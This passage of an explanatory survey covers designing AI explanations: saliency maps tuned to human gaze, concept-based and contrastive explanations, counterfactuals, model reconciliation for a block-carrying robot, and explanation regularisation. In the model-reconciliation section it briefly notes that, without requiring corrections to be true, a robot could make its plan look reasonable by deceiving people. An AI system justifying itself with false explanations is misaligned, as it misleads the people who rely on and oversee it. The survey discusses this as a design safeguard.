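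The groups that used X-Selector had only 39 and 35 people, and everyone traded the same company's shares. Still, the results suggest that showing explanations for several possible outcomes is useful when the AI may be wrong. A designer who selects explanations to persuade people removes some of the information they need to disagree with the AI.

Outsiders may also find it hard to tell whether a company has selected explanations fairly. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) found that even under strong transparency assumptions, cherry-picked explanations can be indistinguishable from ordinary variation. It recommends setting rules in advance for how organisations produce and report explanations. For selective explanations, such rules could specify, before anyone sees the explanations, the goal, who provides input and the largest share of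 an explanation that a display may hide.

### Leaving a feature out of the model

If the model doesn't use a feature, the explanation doesn't need to mention it. In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) asked people how well they understood each feature in two datasets. One was about customers switching phone or internet companies, and the other was about predicting whether someone smokes from medical measurements. They took the eight or nine most informative features, kept the five that people understood best, and trained a model on those. They compared it with a model trained on the five most informative features.

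The two models were about equally accurate. The more understandable model had a balanced accuracy of 75.3% on the customer data and 75.5% on the medical data, compared with 75.4% on both for the other model. The more understandable medical model used age and weight instead of blood measurements such as serum creatinine. When people saw explanations of the same case from both models, they said they understood the one with familiar features better in 185 of 300 choices for the customer data and 200 of 300 for the medical data. Ratings of individual explanations did not differ significantly.

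Using only five features may have reduced accuracy more. In a separate check, models with all 24 medical features averaged 83.1% balanced accuracy, although the researchers had set them up somewhat differently. The method also works best with tables of named features, because an image has no simple column to delete. Where a feature can be deleted, the method avoids the problem with "Friday", since the word can't affect an answer if the classifier never receives it.

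### Why developers should see the unexpected first

For a developer looking for faults in the film classifier, selecting for abnormality is better than selecting for relevance, because the developer most needs to see "Friday". A display that selects for relevance would grey out or hide that word, and the developer might spend hours checking how the classifier handles "dull" instead.

The same belief prediction model could serve this purpose with the order reversed. A simple approach would be to multiply the size of each word's contribution by the predicted probability that the developer would find the word irrelevant. If that probability is 0.95 for "Friday" and 0.1 for both "dull" and "great", the scores are 0.665, 0.04 and 0.03, so "Friday" goes to the top of the list. A word such as "this" stays near the bottom if it contributes very little, even if it is irrelevant.

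Lai and colleagues did not test this goal, but they suggest ways to pursue it. People may struggle to list everything a model shouldn't use, so asking them to criticise existing explanations is probably better. The sample of explanations should include many of the model's mistakes, since those are more likely to reveal abnormal features. The display can show the full explanation and emphasise the surprising parts. If the aim is to discover new knowledge, the surprising parts must also be verifiably correct, as with the tissue around breast tumours that pathologists had overlooked.

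Ordinary users sometimes need to find a model's faults too, because they have to decide when to overrule it. Lai and colleagues point out that human explanations rarely aim to help the listener detect the explainer's mistakes. A designer who copies the way people select reasons may therefore leave out those that would have warned the user of a mistake.

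## Can the map be adjusted to human attention and stay true to the model?

A designer who greys out "Friday" keeps LIME's score for the word and changes only how much readers notice it. A designer could instead change how the scores are calculated, so that the map looks more like what people expect while the model and its answers stay the same. This could make the map less faithful to the model, or more faithful if the original map described the model poorly.

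### Learning from where people look

In *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (2023), Liu, Zhang and colleagues used people's recorded eye movements to tune a saliency method. They tested it on image classifiers and on object detectors, which draw a box around each object and label it.

The eye-movement recordings for classification were made while people either named the object in a photograph as quickly as possible or explained why it belonged to its class, as if to a young child. For detection, 49 people searched for vehicles in 160 driving scenes, and 27 people did the same with another 160. Blurring the points where people's eyes rested produced the human attention maps.

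The method, HAG-XAI, starts from the same ingredients as Grad-CAM, namely the feature maps $A^k$ and the gradients of the model's score $y$. Grad-CAM averages each grid of gradients into a single weight, which discards the information about where the gradients were large. HAG-XAI keeps the whole grid and processes it in four steps:

1. It rescales the positive and negative values separately, in both the gradients and the feature maps.
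2. It blurs the gradients, so that each cell takes on some of its neighbours' values.
3. It multiplies the gradients and feature maps cell by cell, adds up the results over all the feature maps and sets negative totals to zero.
4. It blurs the finished map.

The rescaling in the first step is

$$\varphi(\theta) = a^+\max(\theta, 0) + a^-\min(\theta, 0)$$

If $a^+$ is 1 and $a^-$ is 0, negative values become zero, as with ReLU. If $a^-$ is −1 instead, a value of −3 becomes 3. For a single object, the four steps together give the map

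$$S = G_2 * \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \big(G_1 * \varphi_1\big(\tfrac{\partial y}{\partial A^k}\big)\big) \odot \varphi_2(A^k)\Big)$$

where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the two blurs and $\odot$ is cell-by-cell multiplication. For a detector, HAG-XAI makes a map for each object and divides it by its total before adding the maps together. A small, distant car then counts as much as a nearby lorry, which suits human attention because people searching a scene tend to look at small objects more than large ones.

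Each of the two rescalings has two adjustable numbers, and each blur has a width and a strength, so there are eight numbers to learn. Training chooses them to make the map $S$ resemble the human attention map $H$ by minimising

$$1 - \mathrm{corr}(S, H) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (S_i - H_i)^2$$

where $N$ is the number of pixels. The first part rewards a high correlation between the maps, and the second penalises differences in their values. Nothing in this formula rewards faithfulness, so any improvement in faithfulness is a side effect.

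### Different results for classifiers and detectors

For classification, Liu and colleagues used 144 photographs and two networks. HAG-XAI raised the correlation with human attention in every case, to over 0.7 for maps from the explanation task. Faithfulness was slightly lower than with existing methods in every comparison except the insertion score for one network.

For detection, both plausibility and faithfulness mostly improved. The table shows results for two widely used detectors, Yolo-v5s and Faster-RCNN. The starting point is FullGrad-CAM++, a version of Grad-CAM that keeps the locations of the gradients and ignores negative gradients. The deletion score here measures how far the detector's score falls, so higher is better in every column, unlike in the earlier deletion tests.

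| Detector and method | Correlation with human attention | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yolo-v5s, starting point | 0.355 | 0.010 | 0.448 |
| Yolo-v5s, blurring only | 0.668 | 0.081 | 0.561 |
| Yolo-v5s, full HAG-XAI | 0.691 | 0.084 | 0.566 |
| Faster-RCNN, starting point | 0.535 | 0.056 | 0.776 |
| Faster-RCNN, blurring only | 0.640 | 0.132 | 0.669 |
| Faster-RCNN, full HAG-XAI | 0.720 | 0.129 | 0.670 |

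Blurring accounts for nearly all the gain for Yolo-v5s and for all the gain in insertion for Faster-RCNN. The original Yolo-v5s maps were small, scattered spots, and the Faster-RCNN maps had a grid pattern that came from the way the network processes regions. Human attention maps are smooth, so matching them removed these faults.

Training also turned negative gradients positive. A bright area in the new map may therefore have counted against "car", whereas Grad-CAM is designed to show only evidence in favour. A caption such as "Areas that affected the score" would be more accurate than "Areas that look like a car".

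### Why human attention helped only the detectors

Liu and colleagues had already tested how faithful the human attention maps were by treating them as saliency maps. In classification, they were less faithful than Grad-CAM's maps. In detection, they were more faithful than the existing saliency maps in most of the insertion tests, although the people who produced them knew nothing about the detectors. Making a saliency map more like human attention therefore moved it towards a less faithful map for classifiers and a more faithful one for detectors.

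A likely reason is that a classifier's attention can differ more from people's than a detector's can. A classifier can identify a dog from the lawn around it, but a detector also has to locate each vehicle, and people searching for vehicles look at them too. Where people look also depends on their task. Human attention maps from the explanation task were more faithful to the classifiers than those from the naming task, perhaps because people who only have to name an object can stop looking once they have seen enough. A designer who collects gaze data should therefore check its faithfulness before using it for tuning.

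Even for detectors, a particular map's resemblance to human attention is a poor guide to its faithfulness. When Liu and colleagues measured faithfulness by insertion, its correlation with resemblance across images was 0.09 for Faster-RCNN and 0.18 for Yolo-v5s. When they measured it by deletion, they found no significant correlation.

A saliency map may add little if people already look at what a detector uses. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this with 68 people and the detector Yolo-v5s in *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?*. During training, all participants saw which objects the detector had found, missed or wrongly reported, and half also saw FullGrad-CAM++ maps. Both groups then got better at predicting false alarms and at judging whether covering part of a vehicle would change the output, but the maps made no difference to either improvement.

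People's attention maps in that study were about as faithful to the detector as the saliency maps, with no significant difference. Qi and colleagues suggest this is why the saliency maps didn't help. They did not test HAG-XAI's maps, but those could have the same problem. Human attention seems to improve a map's faithfulness most in tasks where people can already work out much of what the model uses.

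### A tidier map can be less faithful

Blurring helped the detectors, but people often prefer a map with sharp edges around the feature they expect. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) compared two kinds of map for a network that recognises 38 hand signs, many of which differ only in the position of a finger. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that weights the gradients cell by cell, produced compact maps on the fingers, while ordinary Grad-CAM highlighted the whole hand and some of the area around it.

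On 200 test images, the compact maps were less faithful by every measure, even though they look like the better explanation because the fingers distinguish the signs. Here a lower deletion score is better.

| Map | Deletion | Insertion | Loss of confidence when only the highlighted area is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.211 | 0.605 | – |
| Grad-CAM++ (compact) | 0.110 | 0.774 | 97.40% |
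| Grad-CAM (broad) | 0.081 | 0.888 | 53.71% |

Ahmed and Syfullah explain that the network combines evidence from the whole hand, so a map of the fingers leaves out context the network uses. The last column exaggerates the difference, because a compact map keeps less of the picture, which would make any network perform worse. The broad map still does better on the deletion and insertion scores, which are fairer because they depend on how a map ranks the pixels and not on how much of the picture it covers.

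Deletion scores can't detect every kind of sharpening, because they depend only on the order of the attributions. Suppose a map gives the fingers 0.9, the palm 0.6 and the wrist 0.3. Squaring the numbers gives 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09. The order and the deletion score stay the same, but the wrist's share of the total falls from 17% to 7%, and it may disappear on screen. A designer who sharpens maps this way needs to check both the order and the sizes of the attributions against the effects of altering each area.

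### Does the fitted map show the model or the gaze?

A map trained to resemble human gaze may simply show where people look. Liu and colleagues even suggest using HAG-XAI to imitate human attention, so that other researchers can test saliency methods without collecting eye movements. Any evidence that the maps explain the detectors well has to come from the faithfulness tests, not from the higher correlation with human attention, because the training rewarded that correlation.

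This kind of training could go wrong in the four-patch dog example, where the classifier depended mostly on the grass. Suppose the classifier's feature maps also respond strongly to the face, because the network has learned to recognise faces for other purposes. A tuning method that could ignore the gradients would learn to highlight the face because people look there, whether or not the classifier depended on it.

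HAG-XAI has less freedom than that. It always multiplies the feature maps by the gradients, and eight numbers are too few to store where people looked in hundreds of pictures. Liu and colleagues also applied the tuned settings to 5,000 images for which the method had no gaze data, from a general collection with 80 kinds of object, including people, chairs and bottles. HAG-XAI's insertion score was 0.133, compared with 0.109 for Grad-CAM, the best of the other methods. Its deletion score was 0.756, compared with 0.741 for Grad-CAM. The method was therefore doing more than repeating recorded gaze, though the gain in deletion was small.

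The evidence that the adjusted maps are more faithful has a weakness. For Faster-RCNN, the deletion score fell from 0.776 to 0.670. Liu and colleagues discount this result because the original maps were fragmented, and deleting scattered fragments can disrupt a detector whether or not they matter. That is reasonable, but insertion may have the opposite bias. A smooth map restores a recognisable piece of a car sooner than a fragmented one does, so smoothing a map could raise its insertion score even if it identifies the important areas no better.

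A useful comparison for HAG-XAI would be an equally smooth map built only from the detector's boxes, such as one with a blurred spot at the center of each box. If that map scored as well as HAG-XAI, users would be learning little more from the tuned map than where the boxes were.

Two other checks address the objection more directly. The first is the randomisation test, run with the tuned settings unchanged. If the map still resembles human gaze when the model's weights are random, the method fails. The second is to apply the settings to a model with a known shortcut, such as the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow. If Grad-CAM highlights the snow and the tuned map highlights the animal, the tuning has hidden the shortcut the user needed to see.

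### Correcting for the viewer's eye

The adjustments so far have changed the attributions. But people can misread a map even when its attributions are right, and correcting their misreading is a different task.

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 people 150 short English reviews with words coloured in shades of red. Participants rated how important one word in each review had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The colours were random, so nothing about the words themselves should have affected the ratings.

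The strength of the colour had by far the largest effect on ratings, so people broadly understood the display. But ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, probably because longer words have a larger coloured area. They were higher in short sentences and for words with a strongly positive or negative meaning, and they gradually increased during the study. One participant gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7 because they couldn't see why it would be important. People seem to have partly answered the easier question of how important the word was to them.

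Word length also affected ratings in a second study, which used German sentences and a fact-checking task, and in a third, which used attributions from a real model. In the third, Schuff and colleagues tried two remedies with 60 people. One was a bar chart that gave every word a bar of the same width. The other kept the colours but used a statistical model of the earlier ratings to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, then made the colour paler for overrated words and stronger for underrated ones.

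The bar chart removed the effect of word length. The colour correction removed the drift in ratings over time but replaced the original word-length bias with a different one that was just as large. Most other distortions remained with both displays. Bar charts are therefore a sensible choice for short texts, but neither display guarantees that people will read the attributions correctly.

### Correcting perception or satisfying expectations

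Colour correction is meant to make the importance people perceive match the attribution, while HAG-XAI is meant to make the map match where people look. Both change what users see, but the two goals can require opposite changes.

The film review with "Friday", "dull" and "great" shows this. Suppose readers can't imagine why "Friday" would matter, so they see it as 0.2 less important than its colour indicates, and they see "dull" and "great" as 0.1 more important. The table shows contributions without their signs, and its last three columns give the strength of the colour, followed by the importance readers perceive.

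| Word | Attribution | Original colours | Corrected for perception | Matched to expectations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Friday" | 0.7 | 0.7 → 0.5 | 0.9 → 0.7 | 0.2 → 0.0 |
| "dull" | 0.4 | 0.4 → 0.5 | 0.3 → 0.4 | 0.7 → 0.8 |
| "great" | 0.3 | 0.3 → 0.4 | 0.2 → 0.3 | 0.7 → 0.8 |

With the original colours, readers think "Friday" and "dull" are equally important. Correcting for perception makes "Friday" stand out more, which looks stranger but gives readers the right idea of its importance. Adjusting the colours to match expectations makes the display look sensible, but readers then think "Friday" had no effect. The colours corrected for perception no longer equal the attributions, but they misrepresent the model less than the originals did.

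A designer can judge an adjustment to the map by its aim. If the aim is to show which parts of the input the model depends on, the designer can test whether readers' beliefs about this have become more accurate. But if the designer adjusts the map to match what people expected before they saw it, a close match doesn't show that they have learned anything about the model.

### How drawing choices affect acceptance

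The drawing style of an image map can change whether people think it matches an object, even when the attributions stay the same. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, showed 90 people Grad-CAM maps drawn in one of three styles. A heatmap coloured every pixel, a contour map drew lines around areas of similar attribution, and a binary mask showed only the areas above a cut-off. In each trial, people saw nine versions of one map with different settings and chose those that captured the object well.

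As the overlap between map and object increased, people accepted more heatmaps and contour maps than binary masks. They seem to have used the extra detail to discount weakly highlighted areas, which is impossible with a mask because it shows every highlighted area as equally important. Masks can therefore make a map look worse than it is, which is a reason to avoid them.

People also accepted more of the maps that covered the object and spilled over its edges (an average of 3.59 of the nine versions) than of the maps that covered only part of it (2.41). In the sign-language study, a broad map around the whole hand was more faithful, and people may not mind the spillover as much as a designer fears. But Zhao and colleagues asked only whether a map matched an object, not what people concluded about the model.

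They also built a prototype that predicts, for each setting of a slider, whether people will think the map matches the object. A designer could use it to find settings that make a good map easier to read, but also settings that hide a problem. Suppose a dog's face, its ear and a patch of grass are equally large, and a heatmap gives them 1.0, 0.6 and 0.5. Raising the minimum from 0.4 to 0.55 removes the grass, along with 24% of the attribution, and people may well accept what remains as a good map of the dog.

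Zhao and colleagues let the designer choose the setting. It would be safer to choose one setting for all images before looking at the maps, and to report how much attribution falls below the minimum.

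## Can an unexpected focus be made understandable?

When a designer leaves the grass in the dog's saliency map, the owner still can't see why grass would matter. The designer can keep the true focus and change the owner's expectations instead, by adding enough information for the owner to see how a lawn could lead to the answer "dog".

### When the map is enough on its own

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) tested whether saliency maps could teach 1,150 people recruited online how a classifier works. In each of three rounds, participants saw five training pictures with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures. Each round used different pictures. Some groups also saw saliency maps during training, but nobody saw them during the tests, so people had to learn a rule they could apply without a map.

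Each of the three tasks used a different classifier. The first told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second told apart the leaves of two plant families. Leaf shape doesn't distinguish the families, so people had to notice details such as the veins or the edge of the leaf. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table shows the share of correct predictions with the most helpful of six kinds of map for each task.

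| Task | First test, no maps | First test, maps | Third test, no maps | Third test, maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves (Grad-CAM) | 55.7% | 77.6% | 62.9% | 84.1% |
| Leaves (gradients) | 70.1% | 83.2% | 78.6% | 82.4% |
| Foxes (gradients) | 58.8% | 61.7% | 58.8% | 58.2% |

Most people would expect the husky classifier to use the animal, but many learned that it used the background. This is encouraging for designers because nobody had to adjust the maps or add an explanation. With the leaves, people who saw maps did much better at first, but those without maps had almost caught up by the third test. The maps may therefore have mainly helped people find the classifier's strategy sooner, and helped them less in applying it.

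None of the six kinds of map helped with the foxes, and differences in faithfulness didn't explain this. Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed because they don't show which property of a region matters. This is a problem when the highlighted parts of two foxes look alike, but not when one background is snow and the other is grass. To test this, they used a program that approximates human judgements of similarity. The more alike the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, the less the maps helped. This evidence is only suggestive, because there were just three tasks and they also differed in other ways.

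The dog's owner has the same problem as the people looking at foxes. The map shows that the lawn matters, but both dogs and sheep stand on grass.

### What the model uses in the highlighted region

Concept-based maps address this by naming what the model has found in a region. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, present a method that does this without anyone labelling concepts by hand. A language model first lists visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill. A second program finds these attributes in photographs and outlines them. ConEx then runs the outlined pieces through the classifier and computes a *concept vector* for each attribute $k$:

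$$v_k = \mu_k^+ - \mu_k^-$$

Here $\mu_k^+$ is the classifier's average internal response to pieces that show the attribute, and $\mu_k^-$ is its average response to pieces that show other attributes. Their difference is the pattern of activity that distinguishes yellow beaks from other attributes.

For a new photograph, ConEx adds up the classifier's feature maps, weighted by the concept vector, to find where the pattern occurs. Grad-CAM does something similar, but its weights come from the gradient of the class score. ConEx multiplies the result by a separate attribution map, because a classifier can detect a beak without using it. Finally, it blacks out the region and weights the concept by the relative fall in the probability of the class:

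$$w_k = \frac{p(x) - p(x \text{ without } k)}{p(x)}$$

The finished map adds the concepts together, and the user can also view them one at a time.

ConEx had the best deletion and insertion scores on every dataset and network in the main comparison. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, its insertion score was 59.1 out of 100, compared with 58.0 for the next best method and 54.8 for Grad-CAM. Its deletion score, where lower is better, was 8.5, compared with 9.5 and 12.7. So naming concepts didn't make the maps less faithful by these measures.

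In a test of understandability, 58 people saw a photograph with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five candidates, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. They were right 72% of the time with ConEx, and 58% and 34% of the time with two older concept-based methods. This shows that people could recognise the concepts, but not that they could predict the classifier's behaviour any better.

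ConEx can also hide a classifier's reliance on the background, which matters a great deal for the dog on the lawn. The language model proposes attributes that people associate with dogs, and the method keeps those that sufficiently cover the dog's outline in the photographs. Elisha and colleagues consider it an advantage that concepts steer explanations away from incidental background. But the classifier in the four-patch example depended mostly on the background. Its weight for the grass would be $0.40/0.90 = 0.44$, compared with 0.06 for the face and 0.03 for the ear. If "grass" is not on the list of concepts, the map contains only the face and the ear, which will look important once the display rescales the colours.

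High average scores don't rule this out, since the tested networks may have used the object itself in most photographs. A designer who uses concept-based maps should add background concepts to the list and check that the listed concepts account for most of what the model depends on.

### Why this answer and not another

The owner may learn that the classifier is responding to short, even grass and still wonder why that doesn't suggest a sheep. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) sorts saliency maps by whether the user's question names an alternative, as in "Why a husky and not a shih-tzu?", and by how broad the classes are. Fur texture may explain why the answer was "husky" and not "shih-tzu", but be irrelevant to why it was "dog" and not "cat".

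One way to make a contrastive map is to explain the gap between two classes' scores, which leaves out anything that adds equally to both. If the lawn adds 3 to the score for "dog" and 1 to the score for "sheep", it adds 2 to the gap. To test such a map, *Rethinking Saliency Maps* proposes blacking out the pixels the map marks as most favouring one class over the other, in steps from the top 10% to the top 90%, and measuring how much the other class's score rises relative to the first.

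The designer also needs to know which alternative the user has in mind. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tried predicting it. Their task was to choose the best of seven kinds of exercise for a fictional person. The system had four parts:

1. A simulated AI recommended an exercise. The researchers set its accuracy at 71.4%, while people working alone were right about 30% of the time.
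2. A model trained on other people's choices predicted which exercise a typical person would wrongly choose.
3. A third component compared the two exercises on intensity, goals and preferences, and kept only the differences.
4. A language model turned those differences into a short explanation.

For example, a 62-year-old woman called Natalie wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommended pilates, but the second model predicted that people would choose resistance training. The explanation was that resistance training might build more muscle, but pilates would do more for her flexibility. An ordinary explanation listed everything in favour of pilates, including that it suited her fitness and her liking for groups, without mentioning resistance training.

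The 628 participants did five tasks alone, then 14 with whatever support their group received, then five more alone. The table shows how they did on the last five, adjusted for their results on the first five, and how often they had followed the AI when it was wrong.

| Support | Correct afterwards, without AI | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | – |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
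| Contrast with a predicted choice | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random choice | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own earlier choice | 43% | 59% |

People learned significantly more when the explanation drew a contrast with the choice they were predicted to make than when it was an ordinary explanation, and they were about as accurate while using the AI. The advantage over a contrast with a random alternative was only marginally significant, so it is less certain that the prediction itself mattered. Asking people for their own choice first did not help them learn more than predicting it, and they felt less competent and less free to decide when asked.

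Buçinca and colleagues excluded people who scored below 20% from the groups with AI support, but not from the group without it. This weakens the comparisons with no AI, but doesn't affect the comparison between kinds of explanation. A more important limit here is that people learned about exercise, not about how the AI worked. The experiment shows that addressing a likely misconception can change how people think about a task, but whether it would help the dog's owner understand a classifier still needs testing.

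### What would change the answer

A *counterfactual* explanation compares two versions of a photograph, whereas a contrastive explanation compares two answers for the same photograph. The designer changes one feature of the original, runs the classifier again and shows both versions with their answers. For the dog, the software could replace the short grass with long grass. If the score for "dog" falls from 90% to 35%, the owner can see that the answer depends on the grass without having to infer it from a colour.

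This works only if nothing else changes. An image generator asked for long grass might also darken the picture or alter the dog's paws, and those changes might affect the classifier's output. The designer should therefore compare the parts of the two images outside the lawn and include a similar change elsewhere, as in the experiment that swapped markers between chest X-rays.

A cruder kind of counterfactual covers parts of the picture. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided each photograph into 49 patches and searched for the smallest groups of patches that kept at least 90% of the classifier's original confidence. Many photographs had more than one such group. A classifier might recognise a goldfinch from its head or from its wing, and a single saliency map would not show that either is enough. Their *structured attention graph* starts with up to three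 of these groups and shows the classifier's confidence as patches are removed one at a time.

Sixty students predicted which of two partly covered photographs the classifier would more confidently assign to its original class. Students using the graphs answered 8.6 out of 10 questions correctly, compared with 5.3 for those using Grad-CAM, which is close to guessing. Students using the graphs were also more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, unlike those using Grad-CAM. The graphs took longer to read.

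The questions suited the graphs, because both were about covering patches of the same photograph. Students could also click on an answer to highlight the relevant parts of the graph. Their success doesn't show that they could have predicted the classifier's answer for a new photograph, as Colin and colleagues required. Colin and colleagues also mention a study with artificial data in which neither counterfactual nor concept-based explanations helped people identify the features biasing a model.

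### Whether the feature predicts the outcome

The owner may now accept that the classifier uses short grass, but still think it's a silly thing to use. Data can show why the classifier learned it. Suppose its training photographs show 500 dogs and 500 other animals, with a mown lawn in 400 of the dog photographs and 100 of the others. The probability that a photograph with a lawn shows a dog is then

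$$\frac{400}{400 + 100} = 80\%$$

compared with 50% for all the photographs. Using the lawn was a sensible response to this collection.

Relying on the lawn may not be sensible for new photographs, so the same calculation needs to be repeated with data from another source. Suppose a second collection also has 500 dogs and 500 other animals, but a lawn appears in 150 photographs of each group. The probability that a photograph with a lawn shows a dog is now 50%, so the lawn is useless as evidence. A display that gave only the figure from the training data, though accurate, would be misleading about the owner's next photograph.

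For the program that assessed breast cancer partly from the tissue around the tumour, the equivalent evidence was the link between its scores and patients' survival. The designer should say that this evidence is an association in patient data, because an association doesn't explain why the tissue matters.

### How much does the user need to know?

A complete explanation could be longer than the owner is willing to read. Research on planning, the branch of AI that deals with choosing sequences of actions, offers a way to decide what to include. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) describe a robot that has to carry a block. It picks up the block, tucks in its arm, moves and puts the block down. Someone who doesn't know that the robot could topple over with its arm out will think that tucking the arm is a wasted step.

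The robot could leave out the step to satisfy this person, but it might fall over. *Model reconciliation* corrects the person's picture of the robot instead. Treat the robot's model $M^R$ and the person's model $M^H$ as lists of facts, such as what each action requires. The explanation is the smallest set of corrections that turns $M^H$ into a model $\hat{M}$ in which the robot's plan $\pi^*$ is the best available:

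$$\min\, |\hat{M} \,\triangle\, M^H| \quad \text{such that} \quad C(\pi^*, \hat{M}) = C^*_{\hat{M}}$$

The first expression counts the facts that differ between the two lists. $C(\pi^*, \hat{M})$ is the cost of the robot's plan according to the corrected model, and $C^*_{\hat{M}}$ is the cost of the cheapest plan. For this robot, one correction is enough, namely that it can move only with its arm tucked in.

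Every correction must also be true of the robot. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without this rule, the robot could make its behaviour seem reasonable by deceiving people.

The smallest explanation can stop working when the person learns more. Suppose they find out that the robot must also lower its body before moving, but don't know that tucking the arm does this. They now expect an extra step, and the plan looks wrong again. A more robust explanation would include both facts. In simulations with no human participants, where the person's model differed from the planner's by ten facts, the smallest explanations needed only one to three corrections. In another set of these simulations, with five differences, they needed four or five.

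*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) still defines an explanation this way, as a model update that makes the robot's best plan look best to the person too. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that the idea doesn't depend on how the models are represented, so it isn't limited to robots. For a classifier, the designer can write down what users believe about it and look for the fewest true corrections that would lead them to expect both its answer and its focus.

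The dog's owner believes that the animal determines the answer and that grass, if it counts at all, suggests a sheep. Two corrections are possible.

| Correction | Focus the owner would expect | Answer the owner would expect |
|---|---|---|
| None | The animal | Dog |
| "The background counts more than the animal" | The grass | Sheep |
| "Short grass counts towards 'dog'" | The animal | Dog |
| Both | The grass | Dog |

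The owner needs both. The word "short" also matters, for the same reason as the robot's lowered body. If the explanation said that any grass counts towards "dog", the owner would be puzzled again when the classifier correctly recognised a sheep in a meadow.

There can be several smallest explanations, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* reports that people don't find them equally valuable. The method can therefore narrow down the explanations worth trying, but the designer still has to find out which ones users prefer.

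### A finished panel for the dog on the lawn

The panel below combines the additions. All the figures are invented, on the assumption that the designer has already tested the classifier on photographs from elsewhere.

| Part of the panel | What the owner sees |
|---|---|
| Answer | Dog, 90% |
| Saliency map | The lawn in red, with the caption "Changing the red area affects the answer most" |
| Main message | "This classifier relies more on the background than on the animal. Short grass counts towards 'dog'." |
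| Concept | "Short, even grass", with four examples from other photographs |
| Contrast | "Why not a sheep? Long grass counts towards 'sheep', but this grass is short." |
| Altered photographs | The same dog in long grass: dog 35%, sheep 60%. A sheep on this lawn: dog 71% |
| Evidence | "80% of the training photographs with a lawn showed a dog. In photographs from elsewhere, it was 50%." |
| Reliability | "Recognises 97% of dogs on lawns and 68% of dogs in other places." |

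The main message contains the two corrections the owner needs. It should appear next to the map with the reliability figures. The other parts can stay closed until the owner asks for them.

The panel makes the focus understandable without justifying it. An owner who reads it will understand why the classifier was right about this photograph and why it might fail with a dog on a sofa. The altered photograph of the sheep is probably the most useful part, because it shows a mistake the owner would not otherwise expect. Researchers have tested some of these parts separately, but mostly on other tasks, so a designer would need to test the whole panel with users.

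### Can good reasons hide a bad model?

A designer could use the same additions to make a shortcut sound like expertise. The lump classifier, for example, might be using a sign of cancer or a mark left by a biopsy needle. A panel at hospital A could display, "This feature appears in 94% of malignant cases and 6% of benign ones. Without it, the answer would be 'benign'." Both sentences would be true whichever feature the classifier was using. A doctor who read them would have accurate beliefs about what the classifier depends on, but could still be wrong to trust it.

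Model reconciliation doesn't prevent this, because it requires the corrections to be true of the system but doesn't require the system's own model to be any good. Chakraborti and colleagues do allow the person to propose a change to the robot's model, but a doctor can do that only if the explanation reveals that the feature is a needle mark.

The exercise experiment gives some reason to worry. When the AI was wrong, people with its help chose the best exercise only 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people working alone on the same tasks. Contrastive explanations didn't reduce this over-reliance, perhaps partly because the alternative in these cases was even worse than the AI's choice. Buçinca and colleagues also suspect that people were persuaded by hearing why their own choice was inferior. They recommend showing contrastive explanations when suitable, such as when the AI is confident,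 but a classifier that relies on a shortcut can be confident and wrong.

The designer therefore has to check for shortcuts before anyone writes the reasons. If the lump classifier's accuracy holds up on scans made before a biopsy, the panel can present the feature as a likely sign of cancer and give the results from both hospitals. If accuracy drops sharply, the panel should read, "This classifier relies on marks left by biopsy needles. Do not use it on scans made before a biopsy." If the designer has no such scans, the panel should state that nobody has tested the classifier without the marks, and omit any medical reason for trusting the marks.

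## Should the model be trained to look where people expect?

A panel that warns doctors about needle marks does not make the lump classifier any more reliable. The designer could instead retrain the classifier to stop using the marks. *Explanation regularisation* does this by changing the loss, the number that training minimises. The usual loss measures how wrong the model's answers are, and explanation regularisation adds a term for how far the model's explanations are from what someone wants. This changes the model itself, whereas HAG-XAI tunes only the saliency method.

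### Penalising the wrong reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed a loss with three terms:

$$L = \underbrace{-\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}} + \underbrace{\lambda_1\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^2}_{\text{right reasons}} + \underbrace{\lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2}_{\text{small weights}}$$

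The first term is the usual classification loss. For each training example $n$, $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the model's predicted probability for class $k$. The term is small when the predicted probability of the correct class is high.

The second term is new. A person sets $A_{nd}$ to 1 if part $d$ of the example should be irrelevant, and to 0 otherwise. The term penalizes the squared gradient of the log probabilities with respect to each part marked 1. The third term is a common penalty on large weights $\theta_i$, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the two penalties.

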